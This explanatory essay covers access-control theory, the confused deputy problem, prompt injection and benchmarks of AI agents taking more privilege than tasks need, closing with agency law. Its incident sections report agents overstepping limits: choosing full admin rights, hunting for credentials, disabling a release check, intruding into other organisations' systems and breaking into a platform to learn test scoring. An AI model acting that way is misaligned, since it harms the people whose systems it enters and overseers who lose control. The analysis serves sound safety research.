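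A copy isn't quite as good as the file, because it may be incomplete and won't show later changes. De facto transfer can also be within somebody's mandate. If the finance director wants the assistant to see the month's wage costs, putting a report in the folder is a sensible way to share them. Bishop and Snyder chose the terms "de jure" and "de facto" to avoid the hint of wrongdoing in "unauthorized".

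### Four ways to pass information on

Bishop and Snyder describe de facto transfer with four rules. In each of them, A learns something from C, with B in between.

| Rule | Rights that already exist | Who has to act | Everyday version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | A can read B, and C can write to B | A and C | C leaves a report in a folder that A reads |
| Pass | B can read C and write to A | B | B copies a file into A's in-tray |
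| Spy | A can read B, and B can read C | A and B | A watches B's screen while B reads a file |
| Find | C can write to B, and B can write to A | B and C | C sends B a message, and B forwards it to A |

Applying a rule adds a dashed arrow to the graph to show that A can in effect read C. The arrow gives nobody a new permission, but it can then be used in the rules like an ordinary read right.

The payroll case takes two steps. The assistant can read the folder and the program can write to it, so under the post rule the assistant can in effect read the program. The program can read payroll, so under the spy rule the assistant can in effect read payroll too. Nobody has to watch a screen for this to work. Bishop and Snyder say that spy more often serves to join two transfers.

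They also prove a shortcut that avoids applying the rules one by one. A can learn C's contents through these rules exactly when A has a direct right to read C or an *admissible read-write path* connects them. Each step along the path from A to C must either go from a subject to something it can read, or go from something to a subject that can write to it. The payroll path meets this condition at every step:

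$$\text{assistant} \xrightarrow{\text{read}} \text{folder} \xleftarrow{\text{write}} \text{reporting program} \xrightarrow{\text{read}} \text{payroll}$$

Two objects can't be next to each other on such a path, because a file can't copy itself into another file.

A program can test any pair of points in *linear time*, so a graph twice as large takes about twice as long. This makes it practical to search a real company's accounts for such paths. An ordinary access review could easily miss them, because the reviewer would look at the three permissions separately and find a good reason for each. Removing any one permission would break the path, and the easiest fix is probably to give the cost report its own folder.

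Transferring rights can also create paths. Suppose the assistant can't yet read the folder, and the reporting program can't yet read payroll. An administrator can read the folder and has a grant right over the assistant. The program has a take right over the payroll clerk's account, which can read payroll. Taking and granting alone can't give the assistant a right to read payroll, because no take or grant right links the administrator and the assistant to the program and the payroll clerk. The four information rules alone can't get payroll information to the assistant either, because the assistant has nothing to read. But if the administrator grants the assistant access to the folder and the program takes access to payroll, the original path reappears. A company that tested for the two kinds of transfer separately would correctly find no path in either test, but payroll information could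 still reach the assistant. Bishop and Snyder also give a linear-time test for the combination.

Swapping "read" and "write" in the four rules shows who can send information to whom, and so who can influence what. For example, the assistant can use the "on hold" mark to stop a supplier's orders.

### What programs could do and what they will do

Bishop and Snyder assume that everyone on a path cooperates fully, which they admit is prudent but not very realistic. They suggest counting how many subjects would have to cooperate, since someone who needs six accomplices is less likely to succeed than someone who needs one. This count works better for people than for programs, because a nightly copying job moves the data whether or not anyone asks for it.

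Reach, which Miller and Shapiro call authority, depends on how programs behave as well as on what they may access. Suppose the reporting program writes only the company's total monthly wage bill to the folder. The graph still contains the path from the assistant to payroll, but no individual salary passes along it. An analyst who looks only at permissions can rule out reach where there is no path, but can't confirm it where there is one. Reading the program's code can sometimes rule it out in that case too.

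Miller and Shapiro argue that ignoring how programs behave led researchers to declare some useful protections impossible. In their example, Alice wants to let Bob use a service called Carol and be able to stop him later. She gives Bob access to a small program that forwards his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. The program's code never gives Bob direct access to Carol, but someone who looked only at permissions would have to assume that it might, and would conclude that Alice could never be sure of shutting him out. Redell had described this forwarding program in 1974, yet later papers still claimed that systems of this kind could not withdraw access.

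A plain list of permissions understates what people can reach. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. Bob would not be on Carol's list, because his permission is for the forwarding program.

Even simple programs need careful judgement, because a program that writes only the total wage bill to a folder each month can still reveal one person's pay. If the total is $412,000 in February and $416,200 in March, and the only change was one new employee, anyone who can read the folder can work out that the new employee earns $4,200 a month. Judging what a program will reveal also requires being able to predict its behaviour. The reporting program runs the same code every month, but an agent built on a language model may write something quite different depending on what it has just read. If such an agent might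 reveal restricted information, we think it is safer to assume that it will.

### Why no test works for every system

Permissions change as people use a system, so *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes current limits on permission and authority from eventual ones. Predicting the eventual limits can be much harder than determining the current ones.

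Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could always tell if someone might acquire a particular right. Their model is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands can change the table if certain rights are already in it. For example, a command might let a file's owner give anyone the right to read it. A right *leaks* if a command puts it in a cell that did not already contain it. The system is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak.

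A leak isn't necessarily bad, since any useful system lets people share access. To get a useful answer about leaks, a company would first remove the people it trusts from the table of permissions, such as a finance director who could give away access to payroll but presumably won't.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system. Their proof uses commands that imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A chain of subjects represents the tape. Each subject's rights over itself record the symbol at that place and, if the machine is there, the machine's state. One right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system could therefore predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

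An algorithm can still decide safety for some systems, although Miller and Shapiro report that people often read the result as meaning that nobody can check any system. Harrison and colleagues showed that an algorithm can always decide safety if each command makes only one change to the table, but they considered such systems too limited to be realistic. An algorithm can also decide safety if no command creates new subjects or objects, but it may take impractically long. The test for Bishop and Snyder's graphs is fast even though subjects in them can create new subjects.

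Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which overturns these conclusions. They also questioned its definition of a leak, which would include a company restoring the assistant's right to prepare payments after withdrawing it during a holiday. They prefer to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that did not contain it at the start, and they prove that no algorithm can answer this for every system either.

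A company can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping its rules for sharing access simple. Simplicity matters more if its agents can create helper agents and pass rights to them, because complicated conditions on who may create what could make it impossible to predict which permissions the agents will end up with.

Another approach is to check a fixed list of outcomes on a particular system. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) checked three coding agents for 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, it identified the smallest groups of participants that could cause it, whether the agent alone or the agent with a user or an automated reviewer.

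The names of the settings were a poor guide to what the agents could do. OpenCode's "Plan" mode restricts the main agent's ordinary file editing, but the agent can still run typed commands and delegate work to other agents. It could therefore bring about the same 537 outcomes as in "Build" mode, all without a user's involvement. Gemini CLI's "Plan" mode also removes typed commands, which cut the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76. OpenAI's Codex could bring about almost the same outcomes with "Full Access" as when it asked for approval (599 compared with 597), but 279 of them no longer needed a second participant.

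These counts show what is possible, not how often it happens, and they weight reading one file the same as a far more destructive action. But they are good evidence that blocking one tool may do little if another can produce the same result.

### The confused deputy

A person can sometimes gain power without anyone's willing help by tricking a program into using its own rights. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics in its home directory, so the company gave it the right to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

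Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so it replaced the billing records with debugging information.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had rights from both its user and Tymshare but no way to specify which to use. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two sets of rights, but some programs soon needed more than two, and rights over things other than files had to be handled separately.

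The underlying problem is that a name tells a program which file to use without giving it the right to use that file. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names. The program has to open the files itself, and since the user could have typed any names, it needs access to every file the user can read or write.
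- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the user's command shell opens the two files first and hands them over already open. The program needs access to nothing else.

On ordinary computers, `cat` still runs with all the user's rights, but it could do this job without them. Hardy's solution is to work the second way everywhere, using *capabilities*, references that both identify a thing and carry the right to use it. A user without access to the billing file would then have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler. In the payments job, the manager could give the program this week's invoice file instead of a file name and access to the whole finance drive. A company can apply the same principle to narrow an agent's rights each time one agent hands work to another.

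Capabilities do not prevent every attack of this kind. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that an attacker can sometimes influence a deputy's choice without handing it a reference. For example, a program that already has access to both a billing file and a report file might choose between them using a number that the user supplies. Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities stop all such attacks, but a programming language that met them would be useless for almost any practical purpose. They also studied a less restrictive method, which tracks where each value came from.

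AI agents can be confused deputies, using their own permissions on behalf of anyone who can send them a request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for all employees' salaries. The user lacks permission to read the personnel database, but the agent has it for administrative work and supplies the list. According to the paper, the agent should have acted with the user's permissions instead of its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission sets up another agent and delegates the forbidden action to it.

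Checking the user's permissions doesn't help if the instruction came from someone else. Suppose the manager asks the payments program to deal with the week's e-mail, and one message contains an instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The check would succeed because the program is working for the manager, who is allowed to change them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat such attacks, known as prompt injection, as a form of the confused deputy problem. They recommend keeping one graph of who delegated authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. An inbox belongs in both because the agent is allowed to read it and strangers can send text to it. Before the payments program changes the bank details, the company would check that the manager's authority covers the change and that the e-mail's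 sender was entitled to ask for it.

A persuasive message should not count as approval. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates the agents that can send messages from those that can authorise an action and those that can carry it out. In its model, a check at the payment tool verifies proof of authorisation, so an e-mail claiming the manager has agreed would not release any money.

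### Influence among agents

One agent can also gain power by influencing another that can grant approvals. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege does not account for this, because a review of each agent's permissions may not show that an agent with no access to sensitive data can approve access for others. Parisel instead proposes *least autonomy*, which is based on what an agent could bring about together with all the agents it can influence.

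The method starts with *meetings*. Agent U meets agent V if U can write to something V can read, or if the two can message each other. Parisel treats messaging as two-way, because even an agent that only receives tasks can influence whoever assigned them through its answers.

Most companies have far too many meetings to review, so Parisel ranks them by how far apart in the organisation the agents' actions are. If *D* is the number of levels between the top of the company and the smallest unit containing both resources, the distance between two different resources is:

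$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

*F* is between 1 and 2 and is larger for more sensitive resources. Ignoring *F*, the distance between two resources is 1/2 if they are in different departments and 1/8 if they are in the same one. When agents interact through a shared file, the *influence potential* of U over V is the largest distance between anything U can write to and anything V can read. When they interact through messages, the calculation includes everything either agent can do.

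The company then picks a threshold. The *influence graph* has an arrow from U to V if they meet and the influence potential is at least as high as the threshold. An agent's *effective autonomy* is everything it can do itself, plus everything that agents reachable by following the arrows can do.

Suppose the payments program writes its weekly list and some notes to a folder in the accounts department. An approval agent, which can't send money itself, reads them and decides whether the money goes out. It also reads employees' bank details in the personnel records to catch payments to staff disguised as suppliers. The program writes in accounts and the approval agent reads in personnel, so the influence potential is at least 1/2. With a threshold of 1/2, the graph has an arrow from the program to the approval agent. Since the approval agent controls the program's payments, Parisel's test flags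 possible "decision manipulation", in which an agent can influence the decision on its own request.

The test also checks for any agent that can both influence another agent and approve that agent's access, and for influence that connects parts of the company meant to stay separate. To satisfy least autonomy, a company must have none of these combinations, explicitly authorise every arrow, and keep each agent's effective autonomy within a set distance.

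The threshold is the weakest part of the method. Suppose the company takes away the approval agent's access to personnel records. All the remaining access is then in accounts, where the influence potential can't exceed 1/4, so the arrow and the warning disappear. But the payments program can mislead the approval agent as easily as before, and nobody is checking for payments to staff. A threshold of 1/8 would restore the warning but would also draw arrows between many agents that share a folder. Distance is also a poor measure of damage, as Parisel partly acknowledges, because reading a record and deleting it count as the same place, so the distance between them is zero.

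Parisel's method can also miss the payroll leak. When one agent writes a file that another reads, the influence potential doesn't include what the writing agent can read. The reporting program writes only in accounts and the assistant reads only in accounts, so with a threshold of 1/2 the method draws no arrow between them. Bishop and Snyder's rules do find this path. A company worried about secrets should use Bishop and Snyder's test, and use Parisel's to look for agents that could steer others.

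Parisel measures exposure rather than actual harm. An arrow doesn't show that any data moved, that one agent could command the other or that anything went wrong. Effective autonomy is a deliberately pessimistic measure that counts everything every agent along the arrows can do. The paper demonstrates the method only on an invented company, so it doesn't show how many warnings would be false alarms. A warning about the payments program would be a reason to find out whether the approval agent relies on the program's notes or checks the invoices itself.

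## Whether AI agents take more access than a task needs

An agent's permissions often leave it several ways to do the same job. Suppose the payments program has to correct a supplier's address. It could use the ordinary supplier form, which checks the entry and records the change, or it could write directly to the accounts database with an administrator's rights. If the company has given it both tools, neither choice breaks a rule, but writing to the database is worse because a mistake there could damage every supplier's record.

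How much access companies give their agents is therefore a separate question from which access the agents choose to use. In experiments from 2026, agents often used more power than a task needed, especially after something had gone wrong.

### Six tools that all work

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench, a test with 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it alone. Three have ordinary permissions. The other three can do more than the task requires, such as act as an administrator, skip an approval step or expose more data than necessary. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient.

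The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a notice that the service is down for maintenance. A second call works. The powerful tools always work on the first call. The agent has five turns and fails the test if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of tasks. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

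The errors had a large effect even on the better models. GPT-5.2 first used a powerful tool before trying any ordinary tool in 5 tasks (0.9%), after trying one in 13 (2.4%), and after trying two in 35 (6.7%). Each percentage is a share of the tasks in which it had not yet used a powerful tool. The last two percentages are minimums, because GPT-5.2 may already have finished some of those tasks by retrying. None of the errors concerned permissions, so the sensible response was to retry or use another ordinary tool.

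### Telling the agent which tools are powerful

An agent might choose a powerful tool because it can't tell which tools are powerful. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running all 544 tasks on eight models in October 2026. In one condition, each tool's description ended with a label giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In another, the agent saw no labels but was instructed to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try other tools at the same level first. A third condition combined the two. A fourth, the control, added irrelevant response times in the same format as the labels.

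The results for one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, were:

| What the agent was given | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

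The labels halved the failures that ToolPrivBench counts but hardly changed how often the agent used a powerful tool overall. With labels, the agent tended to try each ordinary tool once and then use a powerful one. ToolPrivBench doesn't count this as a failure, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. On another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, the labels cut early use of powerful tools from 18.6% to 5.7%, while total use rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. ToolPrivBench's published rates therefore understate how often some models use powerful tools they don't need.

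Parkinson and colleagues also ran three smaller models with the errors switched off. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks without errors, and used one too early in 56.6% of tasks with them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9% in both conditions, but the original study reported 55.9% for the same model and tasks, which suggests that these figures are imprecise.

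An agent that avoids powerful tools can leave work undone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks, but it completed only 19.9% of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. For supplier payments, we would usually prefer that an agent stop and report, because a manager can respond to a report, but retrying the ordinary tools would have served her better.

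### Training agents to use less

Yang and colleagues also tried to train models not to use more powerful tools than a task needs. They first showed three small models examples of an agent comparing its tools' permissions and retrying after errors. The models then practised on new tasks. They earned 1 point for finishing with ordinary tools and 0.3 for using a powerful tool after trying every ordinary one, and they lost 1 point for using a powerful tool too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed.

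This is a large improvement, but in both the practice tasks and the test, an ordinary tool fails once and then works. The models may have learned that pattern more than a general preference for using less power. The scoring of the practice tasks also gave some credit for using powerful tools late, which the test does not count.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that such training carries over to unfamiliar work. On types of task left out of training, the trained model behaved safely in all 1,020 runs, while the original model, given the same instruction to use least privilege, did so in 689. But the trained model was the best of three training attempts. On a routine set of tasks, it completed the task safely in 97.6% of cases, while the other two did so in about 86%.

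Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from using more powerful tools than a task needs. Yang and colleagues trained two models with an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but needless use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. A request to correct an address, for example, is harmless, so learning to refuse harmful requests teaches an agent little about which tool to use for it.

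### Vague requests and convenient tools

People often make vague requests, and real products offer many levels of access. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on e-mail, online shopping and file management. Each area had 20 *skills*, written guides to one type of work, spread over five levels from viewing information to bulk administration. In 600 requests, the model had to choose a skill, and the correct choice was the least powerful one that was sufficient. In another 1,543, it received a skill with its limits written out and had to choose tools. The models were not shown the levels or told to prefer lower ones.

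Models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of tool choices. When a request made the necessary access clear, they failed on only 3.3% to 16.7% of skill choices. Those rates are similar to the ones in ToolPrivBench when nothing had gone wrong. When the wording hinted at a bigger job than the user needed, the rate rose to between 75% and 87%. GPT-5.4 failed on 92.0% of tool choices when a broader tool was more convenient, and on 96.0% when the request was close to the limit of its skill.

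These figures probably overstate how often agents take excessive access. Some failures were empty or unusable answers. GPT-5.5, for example, failed on 51.2% of skill choices but picked too powerful a skill in only about 30%. The tool test also treats any tool outside one reference set as excessive, even if it isn't more powerful. In online shopping, no model matched the reference set on more than 2.2% of requests, which makes us suspect the reference answers as well as the models. However, two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 requests and agreed on 193.

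There may be no single smallest permission that is enough for a task. One permission might let the payments program read everything about a single supplier, while another lets it read only the invoice totals of all suppliers. If either is enough, neither is clearly the smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services and found no unique least-privileged choice for about 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph and 3.2% of Google tasks.

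### Newer models and the software around them

Agents also exceed their mandate with ordinary tools. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authorisation. In one, a user asks the agent to consult a forum, and it posts a reply from the user's account. The four models tested did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 running in the same software.

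Overall, agents overstepped about as often with high reasoning effort (19.1%) as with low (19.3%). They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). They overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. Consulting may have prevented mistakes, but more cautious models may also consult more. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask permission less often when acting than their own judgements suggest they should.

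How often an agent oversteps can depend more on the software that runs the model than on the model itself. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that also contained the only backup of some passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks off, but in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. A company that chooses a model by its published rate of overstepping could therefore see a very different rate when it runs the model in other software.

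Stating a task's limits also helped. In a smaller set of 76 tasks, removing that statement raised Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect may be weaker in general, since for GLM-4.6 it was 17.1 percentage points in the small set but only 2.6 in a more varied one.

### Incidents at the developers

Agents have made similar choices in real work. In one case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. An automated reviewer blocked the action.

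In several other incidents, as in ToolPrivBench, agents overstepped after something failed. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that got a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. Another agent in the log failed a check before releasing software and retried with the check turned off. Anthropic chose these examples to explain its reviewer, so they show that the behaviour occurs outside simulations but not how common it is.

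More serious incidents occurred during security tests. Anthropic assessed four in which Claude models were supposed to be working in a simulation but could reach the internet because of a configuration mistake, and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic attributes this to recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning about whether the systems were real, and found no evidence of goals beyond the task. In a later simulation of the worst of these incidents, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored.

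### Why agents choose more power

Four explanations are plausible: training rewards agents for finishing tasks, failures make them doubt the ordinary tools, descriptions don't make the difference in power clear, or agents seek power because it helps with many goals. A simple rule shows how these fit together. Let *p* be the chance, as the agent sees it, that an ordinary tool will work next, and *q* the same for a powerful tool. Let *c* be the extra risk the agent sees in the powerful tool, and λ the weight it gives that risk compared with finishing the task. The agent chooses the powerful tool if:

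$$q - p > \lambda c$$

Suppose *q* is 0.95, *p* is 0.90 and λ*c* is 0.10. The gap between *q* and *p* is 0.05, which is less than λ*c*, so the agent uses the ordinary tool. If an error lowers *p* to 0.70, the gap grows to 0.25 and the agent switches. This can describe an agent's choices even if the agent doesn't calculate anything.

The effect of tool failure has the best support, because Parkinson and colleagues changed only whether the tools failed and saw a large difference in two of three models. They did not run this comparison on the larger models, though GPT-5.2's rising counts fit the same explanation.

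Poor descriptions explain part of the problem. If an agent can't see that a tool is powerful, *c* is close to zero. In every model with much room to improve, labels showing which tools were powerful reduced the use of those tools before ordinary ones had been tried. Labels with irrelevant response times didn't have this effect, so the content of the labels mattered. But most of these models still often used powerful tools after trying the ordinary ones. They seem to have known about the extra power and given it too little weight. *FORTIS* fits both explanations, since its broad skills were described as convenient as well as powerful.

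We would expect that low weight, a small λ, if training rewards finishing a task and ignores how the agent does it. Yang and colleagues showed that a different reward can change the behaviour, but they did not show that the original reward caused it. A better test would be to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare them.

The fourth explanation is older. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a capable system may seek them whatever its goal. For example, a payments program that expects errors next month has a reason to obtain an administrator's login now and keep it. Under the rule above, extra access would then count as a benefit, and the agent might take it even when its ordinary tools worked.

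Agents in these experiments seldom took more access than a task needed. When no errors occurred, the three small models used powerful tools in 6% to 13% of tasks, and GPT-5.2 rarely chose a powerful tool first. This is evidence against a strong general preference for power in the models tested. The experiments barely test whether agents seek power as a means to later goals, because each task ended within five turns and extra access had no later use. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a series of tasks, letting it keep any access it gained, and checking whether it collected access before it needed any.

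For now, we think a strong drive to finish the task, combined with doubt after failures, explains most of the evidence. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that takes an administrator's login just to get past an error can do as much damage with it as an agent that sought the login from the start.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's 2026 constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to stay within what people have asked for and authorised, to handle the access they entrust to it responsibly, and not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways.

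OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, says its models' behaviour should be based on faithfulness to human intent. Models should usually treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. The September 2025 edition also told models not to pursue computing power, data or credentials for their own sake.

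These rules clearly count against giving someone full control of a cloud account when the request was for read-only billing access. Other cases depend on the wording. The agent that searched for credentials after a login error did so only to finish its task. A ban on pursuing credentials as ends in themselves would therefore not cover the search, but a rule about staying within scope would. A ban on unauthorised power doesn't determine which tool an agent should choose in ToolPrivBench, because the agent had permission to use all six.

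Writing a rule down does not ensure that an agent will follow it. The models in *FORTIS* were shown the limits of their skill and often exceeded them, which is one reason companies also need controls outside the model. The instruction that helped in Parkinson and colleagues' test gave the agent practical steps for when a tool failed, rather than a general principle.

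## When the law treats tolerated practice as authority

A company may not notice how much power an agent has until an outsider relies on it. Suppose the payments assistant is still a human clerk, who sometimes asks a haulage firm to wait for payment and promises 2% extra in return. The company pays these surcharges for two years. Then a new finance director finds one for $1,000 and refuses to pay it because nobody ever allowed the clerk to make such promises. The haulage firm could probably still get its money, because when a principal has tolerated a practice, courts can treat it as authority.

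### How conduct can bind a principal

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, an agent has *actual authority*, even without an express grant, if the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act done. The best-known English example is Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead (1968). Richards, the chairman of Brayhead, also acted as its managing director and made contracts without asking the board, and the board let him continue. He promised that Brayhead would cover another businessman's losses on money put into a struggling company, and the Court of Appeal held Brayhead to the promise. Whatley (2024), in *Authority is the eye of the beholder*, quotes Lord Denning explaining that a court can infer authority from the parties' conduct and the circumstances.

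*Apparent authority* arises when something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025). The agent's own claims can't create it. In Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties (1964), a property company's board let one director, Kapoor, act as managing director without ever appointing him. Kapoor hired architects, and the company refused to pay them. The court rejected the argument that Kapoor had actual authority, partly because no board resolution had given it to him (judgment reproduced by TaxTMI). The company still had to pay, because the board had let him appear to be in charge.

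Kapoor's position was very close to Richards's, and it isn't obvious why only Richards had actual authority. The difference didn't matter to the architects, but it can matter a great deal to the agent. The American Law Institute states that an agent must act only within actual authority, so an agent who binds the company through apparent authority alone has broken a duty to it.

*Estoppel* covers some cases in which the principal did nothing to suggest that the person had authority. The principal is liable to an outsider who justifiably acted on a mistaken belief in that authority and lost out, if the principal carelessly caused the belief or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. In Hoddeson v. Koos Bros. (1957), a New Jersey customer paid cash for furniture to a man who seemed to be a salesman but was an impostor. The appeal court found no evidence of apparent authority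 but ordered a new trial so that the customer could argue that the shop should have kept impostors off its sales floor. English courts separate the two doctrines less sharply because they treat apparent authority as a kind of estoppel.

Ratification is a principal's assent to an earlier unauthorised act, which then binds the principal as if the agent had had actual authority at the time (DeMott, *Ratification*). Accepting the benefit of the act can count as assent. In Dempsey v. Chambers (1891), a man who did not work for a coal dealer delivered the dealer's coal and broke the customer's window. The dealer billed the customer for the coal after learning of the damage, and the highest court in Massachusetts held the dealer liable for the window.

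For the haulage firm's surcharge, the result depends on what the company knew and did:

| What happened | Route | The company | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager knew of earlier surcharges and never objected | Implied actual authority | Must pay | Acted properly |
| The manager had told the assistant to stop, but the firm knew only that the company had always paid | Apparent authority | Must pay | Exceeded actual authority |
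| The company had never paid a surcharge, but knew the firm was counting on one and stayed silent | Estoppel | Liable for what the firm lost by waiting | Exceeded actual authority |
| The company learned of the promise and still took the extra three weeks to pay | Ratification | Must pay | Treated as authorised |

The original manager's case is harder to classify, because she approved the batches without reading them. The assistant has a good case for actual authority to choose which suppliers to pay. She asked for suggestions and accepted all of them for two years, so the assistant could reasonably believe that she wanted the assistant to choose. She may never have decided this, but the test is how a reasonable assistant would understand her conduct. A court can therefore find actual authority where there was no mandate in the sense used so far.

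Surcharges hidden in the totals are different, because an assistant who knows that the signer doesn't read the lists can't reasonably take her signature as consent to charges she has never heard of. She probably hasn't ratified them either, since courts usually require that the principal knew the important facts. But the haulage firm saw only that the company always paid, so habitual approval can bind the company to outsiders even where it gives the assistant no actual authority.

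Tolerance excuses disloyalty less easily than it excuses ordinary business decisions. If the haulage firm gives the assistant presents in return for early payment, the manager's consent counts only if the assistant dealt fairly with her and disclosed every material fact. The American Law Institute makes an exception for facts the manager has indicated she already knows or doesn't wish to know, so if she says "I don't want the details", her consent may count even though the assistant didn't disclose them.

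### People who hold an office only in fact

Someone may also occupy a whole office without a valid appointment, and US courts sometimes uphold that person's acts under the *de facto officer doctrine*. In Ball v. United States (1891), a judge standing in for a sick colleague kept sitting after the colleague died. The Supreme Court held that defendants could not use the death to challenge his acts. Without such a rule, anyone relying on a judgment or a licence would first have to check that the official was validly appointed.

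The two cases lawyers cite most often limit the de facto officer doctrine. Norton v. Shelby County (1886) concerned bonds issued by a board of county commissioners in Tennessee. The law that created the board was unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court held that nobody can be a de facto officer of an office that doesn't legally exist, so the bondholder lost. In Ryder v. United States (1995), a member of the Coast Guard objected, while his appeal was still under way, to two of the judges hearing it. Their appointments were invalid, and the Court gave him a new hearing. Upholding their decision would have left people little reason to challenge an invalid appointment in time.

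UK company law also protects outsiders, since a defect in a director's appointment doesn't invalidate what the director did. But the Companies Act 2006 puts at least as much emphasis on holding the real decision-maker responsible. Under the Act, anyone who occupies the position of director is a director, whatever their title, so a *de facto director* owes the company the same duties as an appointed one. A *shadow director* is a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow, and owes the same duties to the extent that they can apply. People who only give professional advice are exempt.

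An outsider needs to show a convincing appearance of authority, but whether the person is held responsible depends on what they did and in what capacity. In HMRC v Holland (2010), one man in effect ran 42 companies whose only director was another company. The Supreme Court held by three to two that he was not a de facto director of the 42, because he had acted only as a director of that other company. A payments clerk would almost never be a shadow director, because choosing which invoices to pay is very different from directing the board.

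### Powers that officials cannot pass on

A public official often holds powers that a statute gave to one particular person or body, and generally can't pass them on unless the statute allows it. British ministers have more freedom under the *Carltona principle*, which treats their officials' decisions as their own. In Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943), a senior civil servant ordered the wartime takeover of a food factory, and its owners complained that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal upheld the order because ministers have far more powers than they could exercise personally, and they answer to Parliament for what their officials do.

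Parliament can still require a minister to decide personally. In R v Adams (2020), the Supreme Court quashed the politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because the law had required the Secretary of State to consider the detention order personally, but a more junior minister had considered it instead.

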